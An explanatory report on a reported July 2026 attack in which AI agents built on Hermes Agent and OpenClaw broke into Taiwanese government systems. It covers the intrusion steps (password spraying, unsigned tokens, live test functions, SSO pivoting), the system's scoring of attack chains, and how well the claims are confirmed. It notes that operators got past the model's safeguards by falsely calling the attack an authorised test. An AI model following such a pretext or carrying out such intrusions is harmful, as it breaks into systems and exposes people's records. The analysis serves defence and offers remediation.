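# The July 2026 AI-Agent Cyberattack on Taiwan's Government

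## The attack, the report and the terms needed

In the first days of July 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government computer systems. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal by taking actions with software tools. The attackers took over 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Blanchard and Satter, reporting for Reuters, traced the records to the justice ministry. The agents also mapped 21 connected government systems and scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. The Israeli company Dream came across a large set of the attackers' working files and described the operation in August. A day later, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers overseas had used AI agents against government agencies. Liu reported for CNN in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*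 that experts suspect a link to China, but that neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where the attack came from.

### The sequence of events

The operation ran from 1 to 4 July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), an analysis by an American security company, gives those dates and counts twelve attack waves, or rounds in which the system sent out a set of agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, gives the same dates. Both draw on Dream, so neither independently confirms the dates, and Tenable notes that no company other than Dream has published an analysis of the files.

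Taiwan's own monitoring units noticed what the ministry called an "abnormal attack" in July, but the ministry has not said on which day. Its National Institute of Cyber Security issued a series of alerts from 20 July while the investigation continued. The first alert came sixteen days after the operation ended, but the monitoring units may have noticed the intruders before that alert.

Dream published its findings on Wednesday 12 August in a blog post, *Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia*. The company called the attack "near-autonomous", meaning that it adapted without human direction once people had built the system and set its aim. Dream did not name the government. The Financial Times, which Dream had briefed before other news outlets, ran the story the same day and identified the target as Taiwan. Its source was a person familiar with the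 matter, according to Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. The ministry declined to confirm specifics that day.

The ministry's statement followed on Thursday 13 August. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reported it in English, and 謝 (2026) gave most of the Chinese text in *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防*, for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The ministry attributed the attack to an overseas source without naming a country, and said it combined manual hacking with help from AI agents.

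### Dream and the ministry

Shalev Hulio, Sebastian Kurz and Gil Dolev founded Dream in 2023. Hulio previously founded and ran NSO Group, which SecurityWeek's *Dream Raises $260 Million at $3 Billion Valuation* describes as a controversial spyware maker. Kurz is a former chancellor of Austria. Dream sells cyber defence to governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company employs about 350 people in Tel Aviv, Abu Dhabi and Vienna. On 18 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the Taiwan report, Dream (2026) announced that it had raised $260 million at a $3 billion valuation and had won contracts worth nearly $300 million since it began selling in late 2024.

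Dream has a commercial interest in the subject. Globes' *Dream Security raises $260m at $3b valuation* (2026) describes the company as selling governments systems to thwart attacks by states such as Russia, Iran and China. A report of an AI-run attack on a government by suspected Chinese attackers is good publicity for those systems. This interest matters because only Dream has described the files from direct study. It declined to share the underlying data when Reuters asked, so outsiders cannot check its reading against the originals. The commercial interest is not evidence that the files are false or that Dream misread them.

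The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) is responsible for the security of Taiwan's government networks. The Administration for Cyber Security is one of its agencies, and the National Institute of Cyber Security, which issued the July alerts, does technical work under the ministry. MODA has its own interest here because the attackers got past defences it oversees. In its statement, it gave some emphasis to the point that the affected agencies had already dealt with the incident.

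### Models, agents and frameworks

Much of the coverage mixed up the parts of the system that the attackers used. An everyday task, such as booking a restaurant table for six on Friday evening, shows how those parts differ.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. When asked, it can suggest what sort of restaurant to try and draft an email asking for a table, but the person still has to send the email and make the booking.

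An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and given a goal. For example, it can book a restaurant table using a web browser and a calendar. It looks up restaurants, finds one with a free table, fills in the booking form and enters the time in the calendar. If the first restaurant is full, it tries another.

An agent framework is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model the request and a list of tools it can use. When the model's output calls for the browser, the framework opens the page and returns the contents to the model. It also keeps notes from one step to the next. If a coordinating program starts several agents at once, each searching a different part of town, those agents are called sub-agents.

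Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, the two programs from which the attackers built their system, are agent frameworks. Both are free to download. OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 as a personal assistant that people could reach through messaging services such as WhatsApp, and the New York laboratory Nous Research released Hermes Agent that February. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, sets out the cycle that both of them run:

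1. The framework puts together a prompt from its instructions, its list of tools, its stored notes and the conversation so far.
2. If the prompt is too long for the model, the framework has the model summarise the older messages.
3. The framework sends the prompt to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a call to a tool.
4. If the model has called a tool, the framework runs it and feeds the result into the next round. The cycle stops when the model produces an answer.

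Other features of Hermes Agent help explain how a system of this type can keep working for days. After it solves a long or difficult problem, it can write itself a file of instructions for doing the same thing again, and it keeps a separate file of lessons that goes into later prompts. The system can therefore get better at a job without any change to its underlying model. A user can also set a standing goal. A second model then checks after each response whether the agent has reached the goal, and if not, the agent continues, up to a maximum number of turns. These features are all part of the ordinary public program, which Nous Research offers as a general assistant, not as a hacking tool.

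MODA knew about OpenClaw months before the July attack. On 25 March, its Administration for Cyber Security published *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026), which described OpenClaw as an open-source AI agent tool and warned organisations to isolate it from the rest of their systems. Officials then feared a different threat, that hackers would hijack copies that Taiwanese users had installed, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a web page that the agent would read.

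The attackers used Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, but both frameworks work with many different language models and users choose which one to run, so knowing the frameworks is not enough to identify the model. Dream's researchers could not determine which model the attackers used, according to Tom's Hardware's 12 August 2026 summary of the Financial Times story.

The attackers may have used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or a model that a company runs on its own computers and customers reach over the internet. A company that hosts a model can keep records of what customers ask it and close an account that it catches hacking, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once somebody has downloaded it. Lagonsin's summary of Dream's findings describes the attackers as using "public AI models", which could mean either kind.

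### Three errors in the coverage

Several reports mistakenly described the two frameworks as models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says in its opening sentence that the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but later correctly calls Hermes and OpenClaw frameworks. The mistake is easy to make because people use "open-source AI" for both. But it suggests that the hackers are known to have used an open-source model, when investigators have not identified the model or found that anyone can download it.

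TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) also wrongly reported that the attack used "eight open-source AI models". Eight is the largest number of sub-agents that ran at the same time. Later in the same article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck correctly describes up to eight sub-agents working concurrently across twelve waves. All eight could have run on a single model. The total over the four days was higher. Dream saw sub-agent labels running from A to Q, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026), which would make as many as seventeen. The Taiwanese broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網) reported 81 agents in *「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭*, a number that matches nothing in the other accounts of Dream's findings.

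A third mistake is the date of detection. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Targets Taiwan Government Agencies* (2026), an automated news summary, states that the attack was "detected on July 20". MODA's statement gives only July for the detection, and 20 July as the date when the alerts began going out. The operation that Dream reconstructed had ended more than two weeks before that date.

### Single sign-on, tokens and zero-days

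Three terms from computer security help in following how the agents got in.

Single sign-on (SSO) lets a user reach many connected services with one login. An official can move from the personnel system to the document system without typing a password again, but an intruder who gets that login may also be able to reach everything connected to it.

An authentication token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The system that issues a token normally signs it cryptographically, and a service that doesn't check the signature will let in anyone who can forge a plausible token.

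A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when attackers first use it. Zero-days are usually hard to find, but an attacker who has one can break into even fully updated systems.

Dream reported no zero-day in this operation. It said the agents got in through familiar weaknesses, including guessable passwords and a service that accepted unsigned tokens. If that is correct, anything new about the attack was in how the attackers found and combined these weaknesses.

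### The kinds of evidence

The recovered archive (1,395 files, 160 megabytes) is the main source on how the agents got in and how the system chose its next step. It also contains the operators' notes in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and much of the suspicion about their origin is based on these notes. The archive is less certain evidence of how autonomous the attack was, because files that a system writes as it works are a good record of what the agents did but may omit much of what people did before the start or between the waves.

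MODA's short statement is the only public account from the victim's side. It is relevant to whether the attack happened and whether AI agents took part.

Other intrusions help in judging the claim that this one was the first of its kind. In autumn 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had stopped a largely automated espionage campaign. On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the Taiwan story broke, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking individual who had been running Hermes Agent against other targets. He had accidentally exposed his working files. Tenable found no known connection between him and the Taiwan operation, but his files, which come from the same framework, give some idea of what one person can do with such a system.

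Researchers have also tested AI models on hacking tasks under controlled conditions. Their results help assess whether freely available models could have done what Dream describes, which is a separate question from whether they did. Finally, Taiwan's National Security Bureau publishes counts of Chinese cyberattacks on the island, which run to millions a day. These counts provide context for judging what a single four-day operation changes, but they consist mostly of attempts and cannot help identify who was behind that operation.

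## What the recovered files show about the break-in

Dream's account of the break-in is based on the archive of 1,395 files, which the company found during routine monitoring of cybercriminal activity, according to TechRadar. CyberScoop describes the archive as online, but neither outlet explains where the attackers kept it or why outsiders could reach it. The Chinese-speaking individual whom Unit 42 described in July accidentally exposed his own working files, and the people behind the Taiwan operation may have made a similar mistake.

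*Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) quotes Dream's description of the recovered files as the agents' "complete operational workspace". The files, which the system produced as it ran, include status reports, analyses of the targets and data copied from them. How far to trust the numbers depends partly on which kind of file supports them. An agent's report that it has broken into an account can be wrong, since language models sometimes produce false reports of success. Copied government records are harder to explain unless the agents really got in. "Complete" is Dream's judgement, though, and the files would not show anything the attackers deleted or never saved there.

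Dream notified the affected government bodies through national computer emergency response teams, the official units that handle reports of security incidents, according to Lagonsin.

The published accounts describe the operation as a chain of steps, from entering a first web portal to copying data. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, so some of these steps probably overlapped. The operators bypassed the model's safeguards by falsely claiming the operation was an authorised security test.

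### From one portal to a map of 21 systems

The agents started at a single government web portal. A modern website sends code to the browser to run the page's menus, forms and login button. This code contains the addresses of the services that the page relies on. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes how the agents took the portal's code apart and collected every such address, along with the identifiers the portal used to have the login system check a user.

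This led the agents to the settings of Keycloak, an open-source program that manages logins for many applications. Keycloak sorts users and applications into groups called realms. The agents found six realms in the national single sign-on system, along with its signing keys and every login method it supported. A login system normally publishes one half of each signing key so that connected services can check tokens, and that half alone can't be used to forge them. By the end of this stage, the agents had mapped 21 connected government systems.

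The agents did not need to break in to do the mapping. Tenable notes that they read information that connected web applications routinely expose. Some of it has to be public, because an application cannot send a user to the login page without giving its address. Tenable advises organisations to remove any information from their login systems and web pages that visitors do not need. That would probably have slowed the agents down, but it would not have blocked any of the ways they later got in.

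The speed of this stage was not new either. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck points out in TechRadar that conventional scanning programs have tested thousands of addresses at machine speed for twenty years. He thinks the agents differed in how they linked one finding to the next.

### The public developer documents

A link in the portal's code pointed to a documentation site hosted on GitBook. The site held the official developer guide for connecting applications to the national single sign-on system. The agents copied the guide and downloaded two sample code projects. According to Tenable, Dream called the decision to follow the link fully autonomous.

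The agents then ran an automated review of the sample code, looking for flaws. Of the steps described in the published accounts, this was the closest to a search for a zero-day. The agents found at least one suspected flaw, of a kind that lets a malicious web page make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. But none of the findings produced a working exploit against the live systems. The breaches came from flaws that a tester can find from outside by sending requests to a service and studying the replies.

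This failure is only weak evidence about the model's skill at finding new flaws. Sample code is written for teaching, and the live systems may have run quite different code, so even a real flaw in the samples might not have existed on a government server. The documents may still have helped the agents. A guide to connecting applications explains how the login system is supposed to behave, which helps anyone looking for places where it behaves differently.

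Dream reported no zero-day, and Tenable found no single entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws that accounts for the campaign. It mentions "publicly known vulnerabilities" among the agents' techniques but names none that they used in Taiwan. Installing software updates, the usual protection against known flaws, would probably not have been enough to stop this attack. The faults lay mainly in how the government had set up and maintained its own systems, so its staff would have had to look for them.

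### Services that let the agents in without a password

Some of the weaknesses gave access to anyone who found them.

SecureWorld reports that the agents found undocumented test functions that were still live and returned a valid login session in answer to any request. Developers often add shortcuts like these so they can log in without a password while building a system, and are supposed to remove them before the public can reach it. An intruder with such a session looks like a user who has already logged in, so even a strong password gives no protection. The usual remedy is a release procedure that removes test functions automatically. Regular outside checks for anything that grants a session without a login would catch the ones it misses.

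According to SecureWorld, the Ministry of Digital Affairs found that the AI agents used backup and test systems to reach other systems. This may be the same weakness Dream described, or a different one. Dream described test functions left in working services, while a test system is usually a separate copy of a service.

Another service accepted authentication tokens marked as unsigned, which the common token format allows, so a forged token was enough to get in. Hogue-Spears advises rejecting unsigned tokens and prohibiting the setting that permits them. This is a small change for most services, and a tester can confirm that it works by sending an unsigned token and checking that the service rejects it.

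The agents also found a user database that anyone could query without logging in, and they exported all of it. The export exposed the data, and a list of users also helps an attacker guess passwords because it shows which accounts exist. The published reports do not establish whether the agents used the database this way. The service should have required a login for every request and checked that the user had permission to see the records. A limit on how many records one user can fetch would also have made a full export slower and easier to notice.

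### Eighty-five guessed passwords

The agents took over the 85 accounts by guessing passwords at a portal for government employees. Some employees' passwords followed a predictable pattern based on their staff number, which may appear on a badge, a form or a list of colleagues. Anyone who works out the pattern can turn a staff number into a likely password.

The method, called password spraying, involves trying a few likely passwords on each of many accounts. Many systems lock an account after several wrong guesses, but spraying can stay below that limit. The employee portal also displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, but the agents solved it with software that reads text in images, according to Tenable.

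Neither Tenable nor SecureWorld reports how many accounts the agents tried, so the 85 successes don't show how common the weak passwords were. If the agents tried 100 accounts, most used the pattern, but if they tried 50,000, very few did.

An organisation can close this weakness by giving each new employee a random password and refusing any password that contains the staff number. If login had also required a second check, such as a code from a phone app, guessing the password would not have been enough to get in. Tenable also recommends an alarm for mass password testing that goes off when the same visitor repeatedly solves CAPTCHAs and tries again.

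### Through single sign-on

The agents used the guessed passwords to test each of the 85 accounts against the internal systems that trusted the single sign-on service. Of these accounts, 84 gave access without any further check.

This percentage mainly shows how much the internal systems relied on a single password. They required no further check once a user had logged in, so a person who typed in the same 84 passwords by hand would presumably have got through as well. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the agents' skill. If the internal systems had required another check, a guessed password would have opened the employee portal and perhaps little else. The percentage covers only accounts whose passwords the agents had already guessed, so it does not mean that nearly all government accounts were open to attack. It also does not mean that each account reached all 21 systems on the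 map.

Hogue-Spears recommends asking users to log in again, or pass a second check, whenever they use single sign-on to enter a sensitive system. This makes single sign-on less convenient, so it makes most sense for systems that hold personnel files or passwords. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells access-control tools, adds in SecureWorld that organisations should give each account only the access its owner needs. Under that rule, some of the 84 accounts might have reached only a few harmless services.

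Fixing any one weakness would have left the others open. Hogue-Spears describes the unsigned tokens and the password-only sign-on as independent failures, and the test functions and the open database were also independent. If every employee had chosen a strong password, the agents would not have gotten into the 85 accounts, but they could still have used the other three weaknesses.

The intrusion may also have been difficult to recognise as it happened. Hogue-Spears argues that in ordinary logs this activity looks like a security scan, which government websites receive all the time. He suggests watching what each account does after it logs in, because an account that suddenly opens services it has never used, and then appears in several connected applications, is more suspicious than any single request it makes. An alarm that counts only the requests from one address may miss agents that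 spread their work over many addresses and sessions. Tenable puts more weight on speed, and recommends alarms for rapid testing of addresses and for scans of several connected systems within minutes. The two kinds of alarm suit different stages, since password guessing produces many requests while the later use of a stolen account may produce few. The ministry's statement refers only to an "abnormal attack", so it is unclear which signs its monitoring units noticed in July.

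### The data that the agents copied

The agents copied at least 2,564 personnel records, according to Tenable. Most other accounts round the number to "more than 2,500". The agents also took the export of the user database, details of the internal network, passwords for internal databases and some client secrets, which are passwords that applications use to identify themselves to the single sign-on service.

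The agents may have taken some of the records without using the 85 accounts. SecureWorld says the agents combined those accounts with the services that required no login and with "backdoor access", but Dream's report appears to contradict itself on whether they managed to install backdoors.

The stolen passwords and client secrets could be more useful to an attacker than the personnel records. Someone with an application's client secret may be able to impersonate that application, even after the 85 employees change their passwords. To prevent this, the government would have to identify which secrets the agents found and replace each one. The ministry said that the affected bodies had finished handling the incident, but the published parts of its statement do not specify whether this included replacing the secrets. The agencies cannot replace the names and career histories in the personnel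 records.

### Breached and scanned organisations

The operation is probably best known for involving Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, and several outlets gave the impression that the agents had broken into it. TechRadar wrote that the attackers moved on to "hit" the agency and at least seven energy companies, and Paganini used the same verb. Tenable wrote that the operation expanded to "reach" them.

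Dream's own text, as CyberScoop quotes it, is more limited. It lists IT suppliers to the government, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies, and describes the agents as "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. SecureWorld and Reuters also describe the nuclear safety agency as a target of scanning.

A scan is a search for a way into a computer. The scanning program sends requests to the computer and records the responses, which may show, for example, that an administrator's login page is open to the internet. Finding that page doesn't show that anyone can get past it, and scanning a government email system doesn't involve reading the email. Published reports describe compromised accounts and copied data at the bodies that the agents did break into, but describe neither at the nuclear safety agency or the energy companies.

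The stronger wording may come partly from Dream. Lagonsin, whose article draws on a release from the company, wrote that the operation "moved into connected organisations", including the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies, and that it "reached" the suppliers and the email system. Those phrases could describe either a break-in or a wider search. Dream's reference to scanning is more specific and is consistent with the lack of any reported theft from these organisations.

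The scans were still serious because they covered organisations that help run the island's energy supply, and the agents were looking for the same types of weakness that had already let them into government systems. If they found any, the attackers could have returned after 4 July, and files from the first four days of the month would not show it.

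## What the recovered files show about how the system chose its next step

The agents got into Taiwan's systems through ordinary weaknesses. SecureWorld notes that Dream's report focuses more on how the attack system chose its targets than on the stolen records. The attack system had mapped 21 connected systems, which gave it far more possible next moves than its agents could try at once. The recovered files describe a coordinating layer that ranked those moves, sent agents to try the most promising ones and updated the ranking as results came back. According to Tenable, the operator added this layer to two free programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw.

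### Waves and sub-agents

The system attacked in twelve waves over four days. In each wave, it gave up to eight sub-agents a different target or technique each. Illumio, which sells network security, gives the example in *The Automated AI Attack Has Arrived* of one sub-agent testing passwords while another looks for exposed services. The system then chose what to try in the next wave based partly on the results.

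Dividing the work this way suits language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. An agent guessing passwords at a staff portal doesn't need pages of sample code from a developer site. Giving each task to a separate agent keeps the prompts short, and an agent that gets stuck doesn't hold up the other seven.

The drawback is that each agent sees only its own part of the work, so the system has to connect one agent's discovery with another agent's task. *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* (Cardiet, 2026), a review for the security company Vectra AI, gives an example in which the system got usernames from a service that required no login and used them in its password guessing. That service may have been the open user database.

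Exploring ChatGPT compares the sub-agents, labelled A to Q, to a human team in which one member checks whether another's findings are real and a third researches new techniques after a failure. It isn't clear whether each letter stood for a lasting role or only for the next agent in line, so the seventeen labels don't show that the operators designed seventeen specialists.

### Two layers of scores

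The system continuously ranked fourteen attack chains, according to Cardiet. An attack chain is a series of steps from something the attacker already has to something the attacker wants. One chain ran from a guessed staff password through single sign-on to the internal systems. The ranking depended on two layers of scores, one for individual findings and one for whole chains.

The first layer gave each finding (a claim such as "this service accepts unsigned tokens") a level of confidence based on the evidence for it. SecureWorld gives a positive result from a scanning tool and a "manual confirmation" as examples of that evidence. In security testing, "manual" often means sending a few chosen requests instead of running a scanner, so either a person or an agent could have done this. Both SecureWorld and Tenable call the scoring Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence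 should change a belief.

The second layer scored a chain from two numbers: the share of its steps that the agents had already confirmed, and the estimated chance of an obstacle that they could not get past. The exact formula is ambiguous in SecureWorld's description, which has the system multiplying the share of confirmed steps by the probability of the obstacle. Taken literally, this would favour the chains most likely to fail. The system more likely multiplied by the chance that there was no such obstacle:

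chain score = share of steps confirmed × (1 − chance of a fatal obstacle)

The system's best-known prediction, a 99% chance of success for the single sign-on chain, supports this reading. The formula, taken literally, can produce 99% only if a fatal obstacle is at least 99% likely, which makes no sense for a chain rated almost certain to work.

Even when corrected, the formula is a rule of thumb, not a true probability. Calculating the chance that a chain will succeed would require multiplying the chances of success at each remaining step. The share of confirmed steps counts every step equally, so a chain with three of its four steps confirmed can't score above 75%, even if the last step is very easy.

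The formula also has no term for what the attacker would gain at the end of the chain, or for the risk that someone would notice. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd argues in SecureWorld that an AI agent can't know which of the 21 systems matters to the organisation. The operators could have made up for these gaps when they set the system's goals. Without such guidance, the formula would send agents wherever success looked most likely, even if there was little worth taking.

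### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent suspects that a government service accepts forged tokens. One in five suspicions of this kind is right, so the system starts with a confidence of 20%. The agent then runs a scanner, which reports a flaw. The scanner reports a flaw 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't.

Imagine 100 suspicions like this one. Twenty are right, and the scanner reports a flaw in 18 of those cases. Eighty are wrong, and the scanner reports a flaw in 24 of those. That makes 42 reports, of which 18 are right, so the new confidence is 18 out of 42, or about 43%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation in one line:

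(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The positive result more than doubled confidence in the suspicion, from 20% to 43%, but the suspicion is still more likely wrong than right. A negative result would have cut confidence to about 3%. A second positive result, from a different test with the same error rates, would raise it to 69%.

These results depend heavily on the error rates. If the scanner gave false alarms only 5% of the time, the first positive result would have raised the confidence to 82% instead of 43%. The published accounts don't explain where the attackers' system got its rates. If they were the language model's guesses, the calculated confidence would be no more accurate than those guesses, even though it looks more precise.

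Suppose the system is choosing between two four-step chains, one that includes the forged token as a step and another based on guessed passwords.

| Chain | Steps confirmed | Chance of a fatal obstacle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 3 of 4 | 20% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% |
| Forged token, before the new result | 2 of 4 | 10% | 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% |
| Forged token, after the new result | 3 of 4 | 10% | 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% |

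At first the password chain is ahead, because a suspicion with 43% confidence does not count as a confirmed step. Then an agent sends the service a forged token and gets back a real record. This confirms the third step of the token chain, so that chain moves into first place and the system assigns more agents to it in the next wave.

Bad news can also reverse the order. If an agent had found that the internal systems required a code from a phone, the estimated chance of a fatal obstacle in the password chain might have risen from 20% to 70%, lowering the chain's score from 60% to 22.5%. Under the literal version of the formula, the same discovery would have raised the score from 15% to 52.5%.

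Lagonsin describes the real system as behaving much like this. When one route closed, it looked for alternatives and moved its agents to them.

### Learning Cycles

The system also added new techniques to its ranked list, through a process labeled "Learning Cycles" in its logs. According to Illumio, when a technique failed, the agents searched databases of known software flaws, the code-sharing site GitHub and published security research for others, and used what they found in later waves. SecureWorld adds that the searches concentrated on software the targeted government used. For instance, an agent that had identified Keycloak as the login program could look up attacks that had worked on Keycloak elsewhere.

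These accounts describe only searching, although the name suggests that the AI model itself learned. Looking up an article does not change a model's parameters, the numbers its developers set by training it. The text of the article, or notes on it, goes into later prompts, like the file of lessons that Hermes Agent keeps. The model can then produce commands that suit the target better, but without the notes it would do no better than it did at the start.

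ClawBeat's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026) draws the same distinction, calling the system "a self-adapting cyber attacker, not a self-improving model". The ClawBeat piece is an AI-generated summary of Fleischer's (2026) TechRadar opinion article of the same title.

The difference affects how far the system could go. A model that improved its own parameters could use the gains on any later task, including further self-improvement, while a system that looks things up can use only what other people have published and what its model can already work out from that. The operators could still copy its notes into a new operation so that the agents wouldn't have to repeat the research. Defenders can search the same public sources for weaknesses in their own software before an attacker does.

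It is unclear how much the Learning Cycles contributed to the attack. SecureWorld, Illumio and Lagonsin do not connect any successful break-in to a technique the agents found during these cycles. Guessable passwords and unsigned tokens are well-known weaknesses, so a capable model would probably have tested for them without research.

### The seven discarded false positives

One false finding could make several agents waste effort, so the system needed a way to catch mistakes. SecureWorld reports that the system flagged and discarded seven false positives during the campaign. One was a suspected SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a website's database by typing them into a field such as a search box. The agents later determined that they had only seen an email server time out.

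The delay may have caused the confusion. One common test for SQL injection sends the database a command to wait several seconds. If the page takes that much longer to load, the database has probably run the command. A page that is slow because it is waiting for an email server can look the same. A careful tester would try several different delays and check whether the loading time changes to match.

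According to the system's logs, a finding had to pass six rounds of "independent verification" before it counted as confirmed. Lagonsin reports that separate agents did the rechecking. With the error rates from the invented example, six independent positive results would raise confidence in a finding from 20% to more than 99%.

Repeated checks help only if they can go wrong for different reasons. If six agents run the same delay test on the same slow server, they may get the same false result six times, and the confidence should stay close to 43%. Agents that run on the same model may also misread a result in the same way. The email server case is evidence that rechecking could catch a real error, but it does not show how much the six rounds differed.

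Dream took the rechecking as a sign that the system was carrying out an intrusion and not just making suggestions. That is reasonable if the agents ran the checks on the live systems, because a program that only gives advice cannot do that.

The seven discarded findings do not provide an error rate, however. Cardiet points out that the counts in Dream's account come from the system's own reports. Those reports can list the mistakes the agents caught, but not the false findings that passed all six rounds or the real flaws the agents wrongly discarded. A count of seven could reflect careful checking, or a system that produced many false findings and caught only some.

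### The 99% prediction

Before running the single sign-on chain, the system calculated a 99% chance of success. The agents then got into internal systems with 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%. Cardiet reports that Dream validated this success rate itself, so it has better support than most of the other counts. The close match between the two figures is weak evidence that the system's scores were reliable.

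A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 99% chance happen about 99% of the time, events it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and so on. Testing this takes many separate forecasts. The 84 successes count as only one correct forecast because they all followed from the same missing check in the internal systems.

One correct prediction is weak evidence that the system was well calibrated. The chain's success would be only 1.65 times as likely with a true chance of 99% as with a true chance of 60% (0.99 ÷ 0.60). If the accounts had been 85 independent tests, the same result would have practically ruled out a true chance of 60%.

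The two percentages also measure different things. The 99% was the chance that the chain would work, while the 98.8% is the share of accounts for which it worked. If only 50 of the 85 accounts had given access, the chain would still have let the attackers in. The two figures may therefore be close largely by coincidence.

The formula is another reason for caution. In its corrected form, it can produce a score of 99% only if the agents have already confirmed at least 99% of the steps, which means every step in a chain of fewer than 100. If the system did use this formula, the agents had confirmed every step before it made the prediction, perhaps by trying the chain with one or two accounts. The system then only had to predict that the other accounts would work the same way, which was fairly likely because they all used the same sign-on service.

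SecureWorld also describes this as the system's most successful chain, and the best of fourteen results is likely to make the scoring look more accurate than it was. A fairer test would compare the score of every chain the agents tried with its outcome, including any that scored highly and failed. Dream has the archive and could publish that comparison. Fourteen results would be too few to tell a true 99% from a true 90%, but they could show whether chains with higher scores usually did better, which matters more for choosing the next step than the exact percentages.

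## How far the account has been confirmed

Dream is the only source for how the agents got in and how their system ranked its options. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which could investigate the affected networks from the inside, has confirmed that hackers used AI agents against government agencies in July, but has not confirmed any of Dream's figures.

### The statement of 13 August

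MODA refused to comment when the story broke on 12 August, according to TechRadar, and issued a press release the next morning. Newtalk published *金融時報：疑與中國有關駭客利用自主AI工具 入侵台灣政府網站* (2026), an account of the Financial Times story, at 5:57 a.m. Taipei time, and 謝's report of the press release at 11:34. The first alert had come 24 days earlier, so the news coverage probably prompted the statement.

In the text that 謝 gives, the ministry dates the detection to July and the first alert to 20 July, and traces the attacks overseas. It also made these points:

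- Investigators have finished examining the source, methods and extent of the attacks, and the affected bodies have finished handling them.

- Hackers combined their own operations with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw, in a "hybrid" approach.
- AI agents can quickly link several techniques and use secondary systems, such as backup and test systems, as stepping stones. This makes attacks fast, cheap and large in scale.
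- The government will use what it learned to strengthen its defences, and will keep checking for other possible attack paths.

Some English accounts are more definite about the stepping stones than the ministry's Chinese wording. SecureWorld wrote that the agents "used backup and test systems as pivot points". The Chinese sentence uses the verb 可 ("can"), so the ministry may have meant only that AI agents can do this.

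A later official notice makes it more likely that the attackers used exposed test or backup systems. 國家資安資訊分享與分析中心, the national centre that passes security warnings to government bodies, issued *【資安訊息】因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件,請各機關採取應對措施* (2026), which a university reposted on 31 August. The notice gave agencies one month to take such systems off the public internet. It mentions security incidents but does not name the July attack. Exposed test systems are also a common problem, so officials could have had other reasons for the order.

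The ministry did not explain what "handling" the attacks involved. It could mean anything from resetting 85 passwords to rebuilding the login system. The ministry planned to keep checking for other attack paths, which suggests it was not sure it had found them all.

### What the ministry did not confirm

The ministry did not name a country or any affected agency. It did not say how many accounts the attackers took over, and it did not mention stolen data. It used the word "hybrid" without saying how the hackers and the agents divided the work, so its statement does not confirm Dream's description of the attack as near-autonomous.

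MODA says it has established the extent of the attack, so it presumably has its own counts and has chosen not to publish them. Governments often withhold such details to avoid helping other attackers or embarrassing themselves. The lack of published counts is therefore not evidence for or against Dream's figures.

Neither Blanchard and Satter's report for Reuters nor Liu's for CNN includes a statement from the justice ministry or the nuclear safety agency, the bodies most directly involved in Dream's account, or mentions questions in Taiwan's legislature. Dream will not name the government and, according to Paganini, cites company policy. The link to Taiwan's justice ministry therefore depended at first on the Financial Times's unnamed source. MODA's statement the next day made that identification much more credible.

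*第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the public minutes of a meeting of senior managers at MODA (數位發展部) on 18 August, does not mention the attack. The Administration for Cyber Security's written summary for the meeting covers supplier audits, a contest to find software flaws and rules for officials' devices on foreign trips. But the public version leaves out the minister's remarks and any items for discussion, so the managers may well have discussed the attack.

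Some outlets nevertheless presented Dream's figures as official. A photo caption in 三立新聞網's report says that MODA confirmed the news on 13 August and immediately lists the 85 accounts and 2,500 records. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* describes the ministry's account of the method, then, without indicating a change of source, repeats Dream's claim that the attackers stole personnel records from the justice ministry over four days. SecureWorld's headline calls the incident the "First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government", but the attack the ministry confirmed involved both hackers and AI agents.

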